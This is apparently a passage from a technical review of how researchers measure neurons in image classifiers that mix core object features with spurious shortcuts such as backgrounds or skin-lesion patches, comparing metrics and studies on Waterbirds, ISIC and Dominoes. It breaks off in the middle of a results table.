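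A neuron that needs both attributes is even harder to measure. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, *x*₁ is always the smaller number, so it gets all the credit. If *x*₁ is evidence of a bird and *x*₂ is evidence of water, the neuron would appear to respond only to the bird, even though removing the water would reduce its value to zero. A rival method that averages over different orders of adding the inputs gives each of them half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

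They also looked for an experiment that would check whether a heatmap is right, but found none that could distinguish a fault in the method from odd behaviour in the network. So if a heatmap highlights the background, the neuron may depend on the background or the heatmap may be misleading.

### The core effect percentage: swap one part and hold the other fixed

Chew and Wang measure a neuron's response to a change directly. For a Dominoes picture *x* and a neuron with value *z*(*x*), they compute two effects:

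*E*<sub>core</sub> = |*z*(*x*) − *z*(*x* with the object from another picture)|

*E*<sub>spu</sub> = |*z*(*x*) − *z*(*x* with the digit from another picture)|

The core effect percentage (CEP) is the core effect as a share of both, averaged over pictures:

CEP = average of *E*<sub>core</sub> / (*E*<sub>core</sub> + *E*<sub>spu</sub>) × 100%

Say a neuron has the value 5 for a truck below the digit 1. Replacing the truck with a frog lowers the value to 2, a change of 3. Keeping the truck and replacing the digit instead raises the value from 5 to 6, a change of 1. For this picture the result is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. A CEP near 100% means the neuron responds mostly to the object half, a CEP near 0% means it responds mostly to the digit half, and values around 50% indicate mixing.

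CEP is the closest of these measures to the definition of a mixed neuron because it records how the neuron responds when the image changes. For example, removing a patch would reveal a neuron that followed the patch's edge.

However, the percentage doesn't show how large the effects are. Changes of 0.003 and 0.001 also give 75%, and CEP is undefined for a neuron that never changes, because the formula divides zero by zero. Like the s-score, CEP can also fail to distinguish a neuron that always responds equally to both halves from one that responds to only one half at a time, because both can give 50%.

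Chew and Wang also swap a region that contains more than the attribute that defines the label. A new photograph changes the brightness and colours of the lower half even when it shows another truck. A neuron that responded only to brightness could therefore have a high CEP and carry little information about the label. Comparing swaps within a class to swaps between classes would show how much of the effect depends on the class. Nor is 50% a natural midpoint, because photographs of objects vary in more ways than white digits on black. When Chew and Wang trained a network on data where the digit didn't predict the label, the CEP of its predictions was 95.6%, so a value a few points below 100% doesn't indicate a shortcut.

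The result can also depend on which pictures the experimenter starts from. For example, a neuron might be active only when a picture contains both a bird and water. If the starting picture has both, removing either one changes the neuron's value, so the neuron looks evenly mixed. If the starting picture shows a bird on land, adding water changes the value but removing the bird does not, so the neuron looks dependent only on the background. An average over both groups therefore depends on how many pictures come from each.

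Chew and Wang apply the same formula to whole feature maps, adding up the absolute changes at all positions. The result can differ from applying the formula to the neuron, which is the average of the map. If swapping the object raises one position by 3 and lowers another by 3, the map has changed by 6 but the neuron has not changed. A mixed feature map usually produces a mixed neuron, but one has to measure the neuron to be sure.

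Two related measures don't require swapping. The *core activation percentage* (CAP) is the share of a feature map's total absolute activation that lies in the half of the image containing the object. If a map's absolute values add up to 6 in the digit half and 2 in the object half, its CAP is 25%. The *core GradCAM percentage* (CGP) is the same share for a GradCAM heatmap of the network's prediction, so it describes the whole network rather than single neurons. Like the s-score, both measure location. A map with the value 10 throughout the object half, whatever the object, would therefore have a high CAP but a core effect of zero. Chew and Wang reach similar conclusions on Dominoes with CAP, CGP and CEP, which is some reassurance, but Dominoes is the easiest case for all three because its images are split into two halves.

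### Where swapping is possible

CEP requires a way to change one attribute without changing the other. An experimenter can swap backgrounds in Waterbirds and paste patches into ISIC pictures, but nobody can cut a person's gender out of a CelebA portrait without changing the hair. The two attributes don't have to occupy separate regions of the image. In Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where the colour is the shortcut, colour and shape occupy the same pixels, but an experimenter can still recolour a digit without changing its shape.

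Even that is an approximation in ordinary photographs. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out that removing something from a picture means filling the gap with something else, which may have its own effect. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a related worry that any altered picture may change a network's output simply because it is unlike the pictures the network was trained on.

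Other methods use neither masks nor swaps. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives each neuron one score for the class and another for the bias, and calls the neuron "class-dominant" or "bias-dominant" depending on which is higher. This is enough to follow neurons through training, but it can't show how many neurons are mixed, because every neuron is put in one of the two categories. *NeuronTune* (2025) scores neurons from their values and from whether the network classified each picture correctly, so it needs no labels for the shortcut. According to the paper, most neurons probably contain both core and spurious components, and a neuron marked as biased may represent more than the shortcut.

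### Asking people about a neuron's strongest pictures

Masks and swaps require someone to know the shortcut in advance. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) looked for unknown shortcuts in ImageNet by asking people what a network's neurons respond to. It used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input, because earlier work had found that neurons in such networks often match things people can recognise.

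1. For each class, multiply every neuron's average value on pictures predicted as that class by the neuron's weight for the class. Keep the five neurons with the largest products. A neuron with an average of 2 and a weight of 0.5, for example, contributes 1.
2. For each of these neurons, collect the five pictures predicted as that class that activate it most.
3. Show them to five online workers, together with heatmaps and with altered versions of the pictures that raise the neuron's value further.
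4. Ask whether the neuron's focus is part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most workers choose the main object, the neuron counts as core for that class. If most choose one of the other answers, it counts as spurious.

Altered pictures help where heatmaps are ambiguous. In one example, the heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires, but altering the picture to raise the neuron's value makes the wires stand out, not the cougar. An overlap score would count this neuron as partly responding to the cougar. Singla and Feizi note that the method may fail for shortcuts such as gender or race, which neither heatmaps nor altered pictures show well.

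The questionnaire is the main limitation for measuring mixing. Workers could not answer "both", and the majority vote turns disagreement into a definite label. If three workers choose the object and two choose the background, the neuron counts as core. These labels can't be used to estimate how many neurons are mixed, no matter how many are collected.

Each label also applies to a neuron for a particular class. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found a neuron that seems to respond to mountains. It is core for volcanoes and valleys but spurious for skis and marmots. That neuron may well respond to only one thing, so having both labels doesn't make it mixed. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues) found other neurons with both labels whose pictures looked quite different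 from class to class, which suggests that those neurons respond to several things.

Neuhaus and colleagues also criticise the choice of five neurons per class. The top five for "hummingbird" all lead to similar pictures, and none reveals the bird feeder, although a feeder is visible in 15% of the training pictures and part of one in another 15%. Ranking neurons by their average contribution favours what most pictures of a class have in common, so it can easily leave out a shortcut that appears in a minority of them.

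### What the strongest pictures leave out

Singla and colleagues checked whether a neuron's label holds beyond the five pictures that activate it most. For each pair of neuron and class, they took the 260 pictures of the class that activated the neuron most, about a fifth of the class, and asked workers whether heatmaps from different parts of this range showed the same thing. Most workers said yes for 95% of the pairs. This is good evidence for the top fifth of a given class, but it doesn't cover weaker activations or pictures of other classes.

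O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, showed that weaker activations can reveal a shortcut that the strongest ones do not. They trained a small network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training pictures, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, so the network could use position as a shortcut. They then sorted pictures by the network's score for "square". The six highest-scoring pictures were all large squares, with no sign that position mattered. Of six random pictures with scores near zero, three showed other shapes on the left, the usual position for squares, and two showed squares that were not on the left.

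The shortcut appears in pictures that score near zero for "square" because shape and position are likely to conflict in them. Something else about the picture must have raised a heart's score, or lowered a square's, to bring it near zero. Pictures with middling scores should also help on Waterbirds, where the strongest ones mostly show bird and water together. O'Mahony and colleagues' demonstration is small, with six pictures in each set, and they ran it on the network's class scores, not on single neurons in the encoder.

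Looking only at strong activations also hides anything that *lowers* a neuron's value. Hesse and colleagues say that a neuron encodes the absence of something if adding that thing to the picture reduces the neuron's value. This can happen when the neuron has a source of positive input and a negative weight on an earlier neuron that detects the thing. For example, a neuron that helps to recognise Irish setters might respond to a setter's snout and be suppressed by the snouts of other breeds. The pictures that activate it most strongly would show only setters, so they wouldn't reveal the suppression.

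To see how common this is, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 pictures that most strongly activated each feature map in the last layer of VGG19, an older convolutional network, and pasted small patches into a corner. Random patches lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while the patches that activated the map least lowered it to 0.94. In a ResNet-50, the chosen patches had a statistically significant effect on 2,036 of 2,048 maps. This test is easy to pass, because patches selected for low activation are likely to lower the average. Some averages were also negative, so they must have been measured before a ReLU, and the effect on the values that reach the last layer may be smaller.

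Their experiment with skin lesions shows that a heatmap can understate how much a network relies on a shortcut. They pasted a coloured patch into every benign training picture and into no malignant one. During training they penalised the network for using the patch in its "benign" score, and the share of the heatmap on the patch fell from 40% to 8%. Yet the network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and only 17% of those with one, because the patch still lowered the "malignant" score. Penalising the use of the patch in both scores raised the 17% to 43%.

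A single neuron in the encoder could behave like that "malignant" score, responding to suspicious lesions unless a patch is present. Such a neuron could help a network classify the real ISIC data, where a lesion without a patch is more likely to be malignant. The neuron is mixed by definition, but the patch never raises its value, so its GradCAM heatmap stays off the patch and its s-score is zero. The pictures that activate it most contain no patches. The attribution difference could detect the patch's effect in pictures that have one, because it counts negative attributions as well as positive ones.

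Swapping would also detect it. Hesse and colleagues object that a swap removes one thing and adds another, so it can't show whether the network relied on the presence of the first or the absence of the second. This limits how well a swap can explain a neuron, but a change in the neuron's value is enough to establish that it is mixed.

### What each measure needs and can miss

| Measure | What it needs | What it can miss or confuse |
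|---|---|---|
| s-score | A mask of the shortcut in each picture, and a heatmap threshold | Depends on the shortcut's area; the average hides switching; misses neurons that follow a patch's edge or that a patch suppresses |
| Attribution difference | A mask of the object in each picture, and a baseline image | Depends on the neuron's scale; zero can mean both or neither; can credit one attribute when the neuron needs both |
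| CEP | A way to change one attribute and keep the other | Hides the size of effects and switching; counts any change in the core region, even one unrelated to the label |
| CAP and CGP | Known regions for object and shortcut | Show location, not cause; CGP describes predictions, not neurons |
| Labels from strongest pictures | Human judges, and neurons that people can interpret | Offer no "both" answer; miss middling activations, suppressed neurons and shortcuts that have no visible location |

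## How many neurons are mixed in the networks examined so far?

Researchers often write that many neurons in image classifiers are mixed, but they rarely give a number, and one group found almost none. They disagree partly because they studied different networks and partly because they used different criteria for what counts as mixed.

### Three kinds of neuron on ISIC

In 2023, Le and colleagues described three kinds of neuron in a ResNet-50 trained on ISIC: spurious-only neurons, core-only neurons, and mixed neurons, which respond to the lesion but switch to the patch when one is present.

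This finding came from visually inspecting a few examples. Le and colleagues show one neuron of each kind, with heatmaps for two pictures from each group. They don't report how many of the 2,048 neurons they inspected or how many were of each kind. Their search wouldn't have given a fair estimate of how common each kind is anyway, because they looked for spurious-only neurons among those that DFR had given zero weight and for core-only neurons among those it had given large weights.

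Zero weight is also weak evidence that a neuron is spurious. DFR set 96% of the weights to zero in this network, but it had only 240 balanced pictures, and a fit with an ℓ1 penalty normally has no more nonzero weights than pictures. At least 88% of the weights would therefore have been zero whatever the neurons responded to.

Before DFR, the network recognised 64.4% of malignant lesions without a patch and 65.0% of those with a pasted patch. On average, the patch did not make the network miss more cancers, even though at least one of its neurons switched from the lesion to the patch. Perhaps that neuron had little influence on the score, or other neurons cancelled its effect. Finding a mixed neuron therefore does not establish that the network's errors come from the shortcut.

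Le and colleagues warn that their ISIC findings may not hold for other datasets and that the heatmaps may be inaccurate. The findings may not even hold for another ResNet-50 trained on ISIC. The same researchers trained one for their 2025 paper on a somewhat different selection of images, and its worst-group accuracy was 22%.

### Scores for every neuron in a ResNet-18

The 2025 paper replaced visual inspection with the s-score, the average share of a neuron's heatmap that lies on the shortcut. Le and colleagues trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt) and two vision transformers (ViT-B/16 and DeiT) on Waterbirds and ISIC. All five started from ImageNet weights and did much worse on the worst group than on average. Le and colleagues report s-scores only for ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16.

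| Network | Dataset | Average s-score | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ISIC | 0.40 | 37% |
| ResNet-18 | Waterbirds | 0.45 | 46% |
| ViT-B/16 | ISIC | 0.23 | 16% |
| ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds | 0.14 | 65% |

In the ResNet-18, scores run from 0.0 to 0.8 on ISIC and from about 0.2 to 0.7 on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues write that a "large proportion" of neurons have mid-range scores (0.2 to 0.7), but they show only histograms and give no count. We can't work out the count from the average scores, because an average of 0.40 could come from 512 neurons that all score 0.40 or from an even split between neurons at 0 and at 0.8.

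On Waterbirds, the range nearly coincides with the two cut-offs, so almost every neuron in that network is mid-range. If we take this at face value, the network has hardly any neurons that respond only to the bird or only to the background.

The coarseness of the heatmaps could explain at least part of this. They start as 7 by 7 grids, so in a standard 224 by 224 pixel picture each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Birds have irregular outlines and rarely fill whole cells. Suppose a neuron responds only to the bird, its heatmap covers a block of nine cells, and the bird fills 60% of that block. The other 40% is background, so the neuron scores 0.4 and counts as mid-range. This could also explain why the Waterbirds scores start at about 0.2 while the ISIC scores start at 0. In ISIC, a coloured patch is often some distance from the lesion, so even a blurred heatmap of the lesion may not overlap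 the patch.

Blurring can't explain the mid-range neurons on ISIC as easily as those on Waterbirds, and the example heatmaps for ISIC show neurons that respond to the lesion in some pictures and the patch in others. ISIC is therefore better evidence for mixing in a ResNet-18, even though the Waterbirds scores look more extreme.

### Do low scores in vision transformers mean mixing?

A vision transformer such as ViT-B/16 cuts a picture into 196 tiles and computes a list of numbers for each. In every layer, it updates each tile's numbers with a weighted average of information from all the tiles, so information about a coloured patch can reach the tiles on the lesion within a single layer. The weights are called *attention*, and each layer has several *heads*, which are parallel units with separate attention weights.

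Le and colleagues found no clear set of spurious neurons in ViT-B/16 like the one in ResNet-18. Some neurons' heatmaps focused more on the lesion or the patch, but most were spread more widely over the image. Le and colleagues suspect that attention lets the network use both attributes at once, and they conclude that the network encodes them jointly.

The s-scores alone don't support that conclusion. A low s-score is supposed to mean that a neuron responds little to the shortcut. By that measure, ViT-B/16's neurons respond less to the shortcut than ResNet-18's, so the model should also rely on it less. But its worst-group accuracy on ISIC was less than half that of ResNet-18.

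Le and colleagues also plotted the encoder's outputs with t-SNE, a method that places pictures with similar neuron values close together. In the ViT-B/16 plots, pictures grouped by shortcut and the classes overlapped. In the ResNet-18 plots, the classes were separate, and pictures grouped by shortcut within each class. The transformer's neurons clearly carried information about the shortcut that their s-scores did not reflect.

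Diffuse heatmaps could explain the low average on ISIC, but not the one on Waterbirds, for the reason given earlier. If patches cover about a fifth of a typical ISIC picture, heatmaps with no focus would give an average close to the observed 0.23.

GradCAM is also less direct for a transformer. In a ResNet, a neuron's heatmap is its own feature map. ViT-B/16 normally takes its output from an extra token that doesn't correspond to any location in the image, so no neuron has its own map. GradCAM has to combine many maps, weighted by gradients, and the result depends on which layer it uses. Le and colleagues don't name the layer. The low scores they report may reflect diffuse responses, empty heatmaps or a poorly suited method, and are compatible with any amount of mixing.

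Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, avoided heatmaps of this kind. They point to earlier work in which some heatmap methods produced plausible pictures even for networks with random weights. Their own method removes one tile at a time and records how much the network's confidence in the correct class falls:

influence of tile *k* = confidence with all tiles − confidence without tile *k*

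A transformer accepts any number of tiles, so nothing has to fill the gap and possibly affect the result.

Kang and colleagues then divided the average influence of tiles outside the object's bounding box by the average influence of tiles inside it. They did this for three ViT-B/16 networks on 26,317 ImageNet pictures that all three classified correctly. The ratio was 0.54 for a network trained with labels, and 0.33 (DINO) and 0.61 (MAE) for two networks whose main training used no labels. All three had the same architecture, so the differences came from training. A result for one ViT-B/16 therefore may not hold for another, or for vision transformers in general.

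Like the attribution difference, these ratios can understate the influence of the surroundings as a whole. For objects that covered at most 40 tiles, the network trained with labels had a ratio of 0.37. At that ratio, if an object covers exactly 40 tiles, the other 156 together have about 1.4 times its influence. Removing one tile at a time also underestimates the influence of a shortcut that fills much of the picture, such as a lake, because the rest of it is still visible.

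Kang and colleagues scored predictions, not neurons, so they did not count mixed neurons either. But the method would work just as well with a neuron's value in place of the confidence. It could then separate neurons that respond weakly to the whole picture from neurons that respond strongly to both the lesion and the patch.

### Attention between the lesion and the patch

The other evidence for joint encoding in ViT-B/16 comes from its attention weights. Le and colleagues picked one tile on a lesion and mapped its attention weights across all 12 layers. The highest weights mostly linked it to other tiles on the lesion or the skin, but in layers 8 and 9 attention between the lesion tile and the coloured patch was also high. In layer 9, this attention came from heads 4, 5, 6 and 12. When they started from a tile on the patch instead, the highest weights linked it to other tiles on the patch,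 so the patch's outline was visible in the map.

This shows how the two attributes could mix before the last layer. Whether they do depends on the direction of the attention. Le and colleagues write in their text that they measured how much each tile influences the chosen one. Such influence would bring information about the patch into the lesion tile. But the label in their figure describes the reverse, with the other tiles drawing on the chosen one.

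The maps also come from a single example. Attention weights measure how strongly one tile draws on another, but not what information it takes. Even if these heads combine lesion and patch, later layers may separate them again. The maps are therefore a good reason to test the neurons of ViT-B/16 for mixing, but they can't replace that test.

### A network with separate neurons for the shortcut

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Complexity Matters*, reporting that networks learn core and spurious attributes in two separate subnetworks with very few neurons in common. Their clearest evidence comes from artificial data in which they fully controlled both attributes.

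Each example in these data is a list of +1s and −1s. Some positions are core, some are spurious, and the rest are noise. A rule applied to the core positions gives the label. A second, usually simpler rule applied to the spurious positions agrees with the label in a fraction λ of the examples. This second rule is useless at λ = 0.5 and a strong shortcut at λ = 0.9.

Qiu and colleagues used two types of rule. *Parity* multiplies all the entries. The *staircase* rule adds up products of growing length and takes the sign:

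*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + …

For the entries 1, −1, −1, the parity is 1 × (−1) × (−1) = 1. The staircase sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so that rule also gives +1. Both rules get harder with more entries, so Qiu and colleagues could set the difficulty of the shortcut. They used 4 spurious and 10 core positions for parity, and 7 spurious and 14 core positions for the staircase, with λ = 0.9 for both.

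The network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. A neuron can respond only to entries to which it gives nonzero weight, so one with zero weight on every spurious position cannot respond to the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues called a neuron spurious if its larger weights late in training were on spurious positions, and core if they were on core positions.

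They then followed the weights through training. Almost all the spurious neurons kept their large weights on spurious positions. The core neurons started with no large weights on spurious positions and slowly built up weight on core positions. This happened with both the parity and the staircase rules, although the network learned the parity shortcut well before the core rule and learned the two staircase rules largely at the same time. In a four-layer network trained on the staircase data, they sorted the neurons in each layer by which neurons in the layer below they relied on, and again found two groups.

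For these networks, the evidence that neurons separate the object from the shortcut is more direct than any heatmap, but it doesn't include a count of mixed neurons. Sorting neurons by their larger weights leaves no category for mixed ones, and the published plots show only selected neurons and random batches from the 100. A few neurons with sizeable weights on both kinds of position could have gone unreported.

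### How the shortcut slows the core attribute down

Qiu and colleagues also analysed mathematically what happens once such a network has learned the shortcut. The best score that uses only the shortcut is log(λ/(1 − λ)) in favour of the label it suggests, which is about 2.2 for λ = 0.9. From then on, each example pushes the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. When the shortcut is right, which happens with probability λ, that probability is 1 − λ. When the shortcut is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − λ, it is λ. The average push towards the core rule is therefore

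λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

Without a useful shortcut, λ is 0.5 and the push is 0.5, so a useful shortcut multiplies the push by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.36 for λ = 0.9 and 0.19 for λ = 0.95. The network still learns the core rule, but more slowly. In the experiments, the delay stayed small until λ reached about 0.8 and then grew sharply.

A second result is that training stops changing a spurious neuron's core weights if each of the neuron's weights on the spurious positions is larger than all its core weights combined, and the core part of the network is equally confident on every example. A neuron that initially relies on the shortcut then continues to rely on it, and other neurons have to learn the core rule.

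The shortcut neurons also keep their influence on the score. If the core part contributes γ<sub>c</sub> and the shortcut part contributes γ<sub>s</sub>, with φ(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*)), the average loss is

−λ log φ(γ<sub>c</sub> + γ<sub>s</sub>) − (1 − λ) log φ(γ<sub>c</sub> − γ<sub>s</sub>)

For λ = 0.9, the best γ<sub>s</sub> is 2.2 when the core part contributes nothing, and it falls towards 1.1 as the core part grows more confident. Qiu and colleagues write that it tends to zero in this limit, but minimising the formula gives a limit of half of log(λ/(1 − λ)). With balanced data, λ is 0.5 and the best γ<sub>s</sub> is zero.

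In a separated network, last-layer retraining only has to reduce the weights on the shortcut neurons. On the parity task, retraining on balanced data cut the average last-layer weight of shortcut neurons from 0.97 to 0.01, while the average for core neurons fell from 1.53 to 0.57.

This analysis assumes that the network has split into two parts, so it can't be evidence of the split. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that proving the parts stay separate would be particularly hard.

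### Counting neurons in photographs

A neuron near the end of a ResNet-50 has no weights on individual attributes, so Qiu and colleagues sorted neurons differently on image datasets. They fitted one last layer to predict the core attribute and another to predict the spurious one. They counted a neuron as core if its weight in the first fit exceeded a threshold, spurious if its weight in the second did, and intersecting if both did. The threshold was 0.01 for Waterbirds and CelebA and 0.05 for Dominoes.

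The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the overlap expected if both sets were chosen at random from the 2,048 neurons of a ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Core neurons | Spurious neurons | Intersecting neurons | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

The overlaps are about as large as two random selections would produce, and if anything slightly larger. Qiu and colleagues interpret their small size as a sign of separate subnetworks, but if the network kept the attributes apart, neurons useful for one should be *less* likely than average to be useful for the other. The counts don't show this tendency. They don't show the opposite either, because the comparison assumes that all 2,048 neurons were equally available. If only half of them varied enough to be useful, the expected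 overlaps would double, and the observed ones would be small by comparison.

Qiu and colleagues also tested how much the intersecting neurons matter by removing their weights. They report the results as correlations, meaning the share of correct predictions minus the share of wrong ones. For the bird in Waterbirds, the correlation fell from 0.834 to 0.779, so accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.0%. Accuracy for the core attribute fell by 0.2 percentage points on Dominoes and 1.1 on CelebA. Accuracy for the spurious attribute fell by 0.5 points on Waterbirds and 1.8 on CelebA, and stayed at 100% on Dominoes.

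These drops seem small, and the core attribute clearly remains readable without the intersecting neurons. But on Waterbirds, removing 6 of 135 core neurons raised the number of errors by about a third. Those six apparently mattered far out of proportion to their number, unless refitting the remaining weights would have made up the loss. Qiu and colleagues don't mention a refit.

### Why the answers differ

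Part of the disagreement comes from the task. In the artificial data, the two attributes occupy different input positions, and the hidden neurons take their input directly from those positions. When the input is a photograph, dozens of layers combine nearby pixels before the signal reaches the neurons at the end of the encoder. Qiu and colleagues note that the two attributes are completely separate in their dataset, which may not be true of real data.

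But the task can't be the whole explanation, because results on Dominoes also differ. Qiu and colleagues found 5 intersecting neurons there, while Chew and Wang swapped the halves of Dominoes pictures and found that neurons in a ResNet-18 typically respond to both halves. The two groups used different networks and different numbers of classes. More importantly, Chew and Wang measured what changes a neuron's value, while Qiu and colleagues used last-layer weights, which show whether a neuron is useful in combination with the others.

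A small example shows how far these can diverge. Let *b* be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let *w* be +1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose an encoder has two neurons:

*z*₁ = *b* + *w*
*z*₂ = *w*

The first neuron, *z*₁, is mixed, and the second, *z*₂, responds only to the background. The last layer needs both to predict the bird, since *b* = *z*₁ − *z*₂, but needs only *z*₂ to predict the background. Under the weight criterion, *z*₁ counts as core because it has a weight only in the bird fit, and *z*₂ counts as intersecting because it has a weight in both fits. Both labels misdescribe what the neurons respond to. A network can therefore have few intersecting neurons and still have many mixed ones.

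The weights can also mislead when many neurons carry similar information. A fit that favours few or small weights may give one of ten similar neurons a large weight and leave the other nine below the threshold. Those nine then count as neither core nor spurious, even if all ten are mixed. On Waterbirds, about 1,850 of the 2,048 neurons fell into neither set, and the method does not show whether they are mixed.

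All of these results depend on thresholds. If a lower threshold had doubled the number of neurons in each of Qiu and colleagues' sets, the overlap expected by chance would have been four times as large. The s-score has the same weakness. Its mid-range, 0.2–0.7, covers half of the scale, and narrowing it to 0.4–0.6 would reclassify many mixed neurons as core or spurious without any change in the network.

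Training settings matter as well. The class score that *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* gives each neuron is a measure of selectivity:

selectivity = ρ × (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

Here *m*₁ is the neuron's average value on its strongest class, *m*₂ is its average on the other classes, and ρ is the share of pictures of the strongest class on which it is active. A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 that is active on 80% of those pictures scores 0.8 × 2/4 = 0.4. The test pictures no longer pair class and shortcut, so a high score reflects a response to the core attribute and not just to something that accompanies it. On several datasets, average selectivity rose with the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Neurons in two networks with the same architecture may therefore respond differently just because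 the learning rates differed.

Plotting this score against the matching score for the shortcut, with one point per neuron, would show roughly how many neurons are mixed, since a neuron with high scores for both would be mixed. The paper reports averages over neurons instead.

### Which networks have mostly mixed neurons?

The evidence that most neurons are mixed is strongest for ResNet-18, especially on Dominoes, where Chew and Wang changed one attribute at a time. On ISIC, the heatmaps suggest that a large share of neurons respond to both the lesion and the patch, though nobody has counted them. On Waterbirds, almost all neurons have mid-range scores, but coarse heatmaps could produce many of these scores.

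It has not been established that most neurons in ResNet-50 mix the object with the shortcut. Le and colleagues showed that at least one mixed neuron exists on ISIC. Qiu and colleagues found small overlaps, which don't show whether most neurons are mixed. Other evidence points towards partial separation. Darbinyan and colleagues found that some neurons in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lean clearly towards the bird or the background, unlike those in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels.

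ViT-B/16 clearly encodes the shortcut but has no obvious group of spurious neurons. We can't tell much from its low s-scores about how many of its neurons are mixed. Le and colleagues report no neuron scores for ResNeXt or DeiT. The claim is probably false for Qiu and colleagues' small networks on artificial data.

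## Why do neurons come to mix the two?

In a convolutional network, each neuron feeding the last layer is usually the average of one feature map. If a map responds to the bird at some positions and to the water at others, the average depends on both, even if each position depends on only one. This averaging is the best-tested explanation for mixed neurons, but it doesn't explain why the same map would respond to both attributes. Most of the other explanations concern how training could produce such maps.

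### Global average pooling

Chew and Wang trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on their ten-class version of Dominoes and measured the core effect percentage (CEP), the share of a response to swapping image halves that comes from the object half. Whole feature maps had CEPs around 50%, but single positions within them often had CEPs near 0% or 100%, so they responded almost entirely to one half of the image. After pooling across positions, the neurons responded to both the object and the shortcut.

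A map with two positions shows how averaging can mix the digit and the object. Suppose the upper position has the value 3 and depends only on the digit, and the lower one has the value 5 and depends only on the object. The neuron is their average, 4. If a new digit lowers the upper value to 1, the neuron falls to 3. If a new object instead lowers the lower value to 1, the neuron falls to 2. The neuron is mixed because it changes with both the digit and the object, even though each position is pure.

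The clean separation between positions is partly due to the dataset, Dominoes. Convolutions combine nearby pixels, so a position in the upper rows of a feature map gets most of its input from the digit. In Waterbirds, the bird can be anywhere in the picture, so many positions will cover both bird and background. Chew and Wang measured CEP only on Dominoes.

They also trained a control network on Dominoes pictures in which the digit did not predict the object. This network had the same architecture, including the pooling, but the values for its maps, neurons and predictions were all close to 100%. Pooling therefore does not cause mixing on its own. It merges the two attributes only when one map responds to both.

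### Replacing the average with attention

If averaging over positions does the damage, a network that weights positions differently should do better. Pooling computes neuron *j* from the values *A*<sub>j</sub>(*p*) of its map at *P* positions:

*z*<sub>j</sub> = Σ (1/*P*) *A*<sub>j</sub>(*p*)

Chew and Wang's replacement, deep attention reweighting (DAR), uses weights that depend on the picture:

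*z*<sub>j</sub> = Σ *a*<sub>j</sub>(*p*) *A*<sub>j</sub>(*p*)

In the example with two positions, weights of 0 and 1 would give a neuron whose value, 5, does not depend on the digit. Fixed weights might work for Dominoes but not for photographs, where the object's position varies from image to image.

DAR computes the weights by attention. It compares a learned list of numbers, the query *q*, with a list *k*(*p*) computed from the values of all the maps at position *p*:

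*a*(*p*) = exp(*q* · *k*(*p*)/√*d*) / Σ exp(*q* · *k*(*p*′)/√*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over all positions *p*′, so the weights add up to 1. The full module has several queries and heads. Its first layer adjusts the queries to the picture before the second layer uses them. Chew and Wang left out the usual information about each position's location so that the weights would depend on content. They kept the encoder fixed and trained only this module and a new last layer, on 1,000 images in which the shortcut did not predict the label.

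They compared the result with DFR and with two extended versions that retrain more of the network but keep the pooling. The table gives the CEP of the predictions and the core GradCAM percentage (CGP), the share of the prediction's heatmap that lies on the object half.

| What Chew and Wang trained on balanced data | CEP | CGP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard training only) | 69.9% | 66.8% |
| Last layer (DFR) | 81.6% | 70.0% |
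| Last layer and an added layer before it | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Last layer and the last convolution | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| Last layer and attention module (DAR) | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Control: standard training, digit uninformative | 95.6% | 91.0% |

DFR closed a little under half of the gap in CEP between standard training and the control, and DAR closed nearly all of it. The two measures rank the two extended versions of DFR in opposite orders, so the small difference between these versions means little. When Chew and Wang trained the attention module to predict the digit instead, the CEP fell to 6.1%. The same fixed feature maps therefore contained both attributes in a form that the module could separate.

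DAR also passes the map values through learned matrices that recombine the maps, a step described in Chew and Wang's appendix but omitted from the short formula. Some of DAR's advantage could come from this recombination rather than from weighting positions. The two extended versions of DFR make this less likely, since each changes how the network combines features and neither performs nearly as well as DAR. Chew and Wang also note that retraining the last convolution adjusts more weights than DAR does, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain the result.

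### Large changes in CEP, small gains in accuracy

Chew and Wang compared the methods on six datasets by their average accuracy on the minority groups. Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs in which the breed correlates with the scenery. Spuco-Animals has four classes of birds and dogs with matching backgrounds, and UrbanCars pairs cars with both a background and an accompanying object.

| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | DAR | Gain over DFR (points) |
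|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% | 3.4 |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 4.0 |
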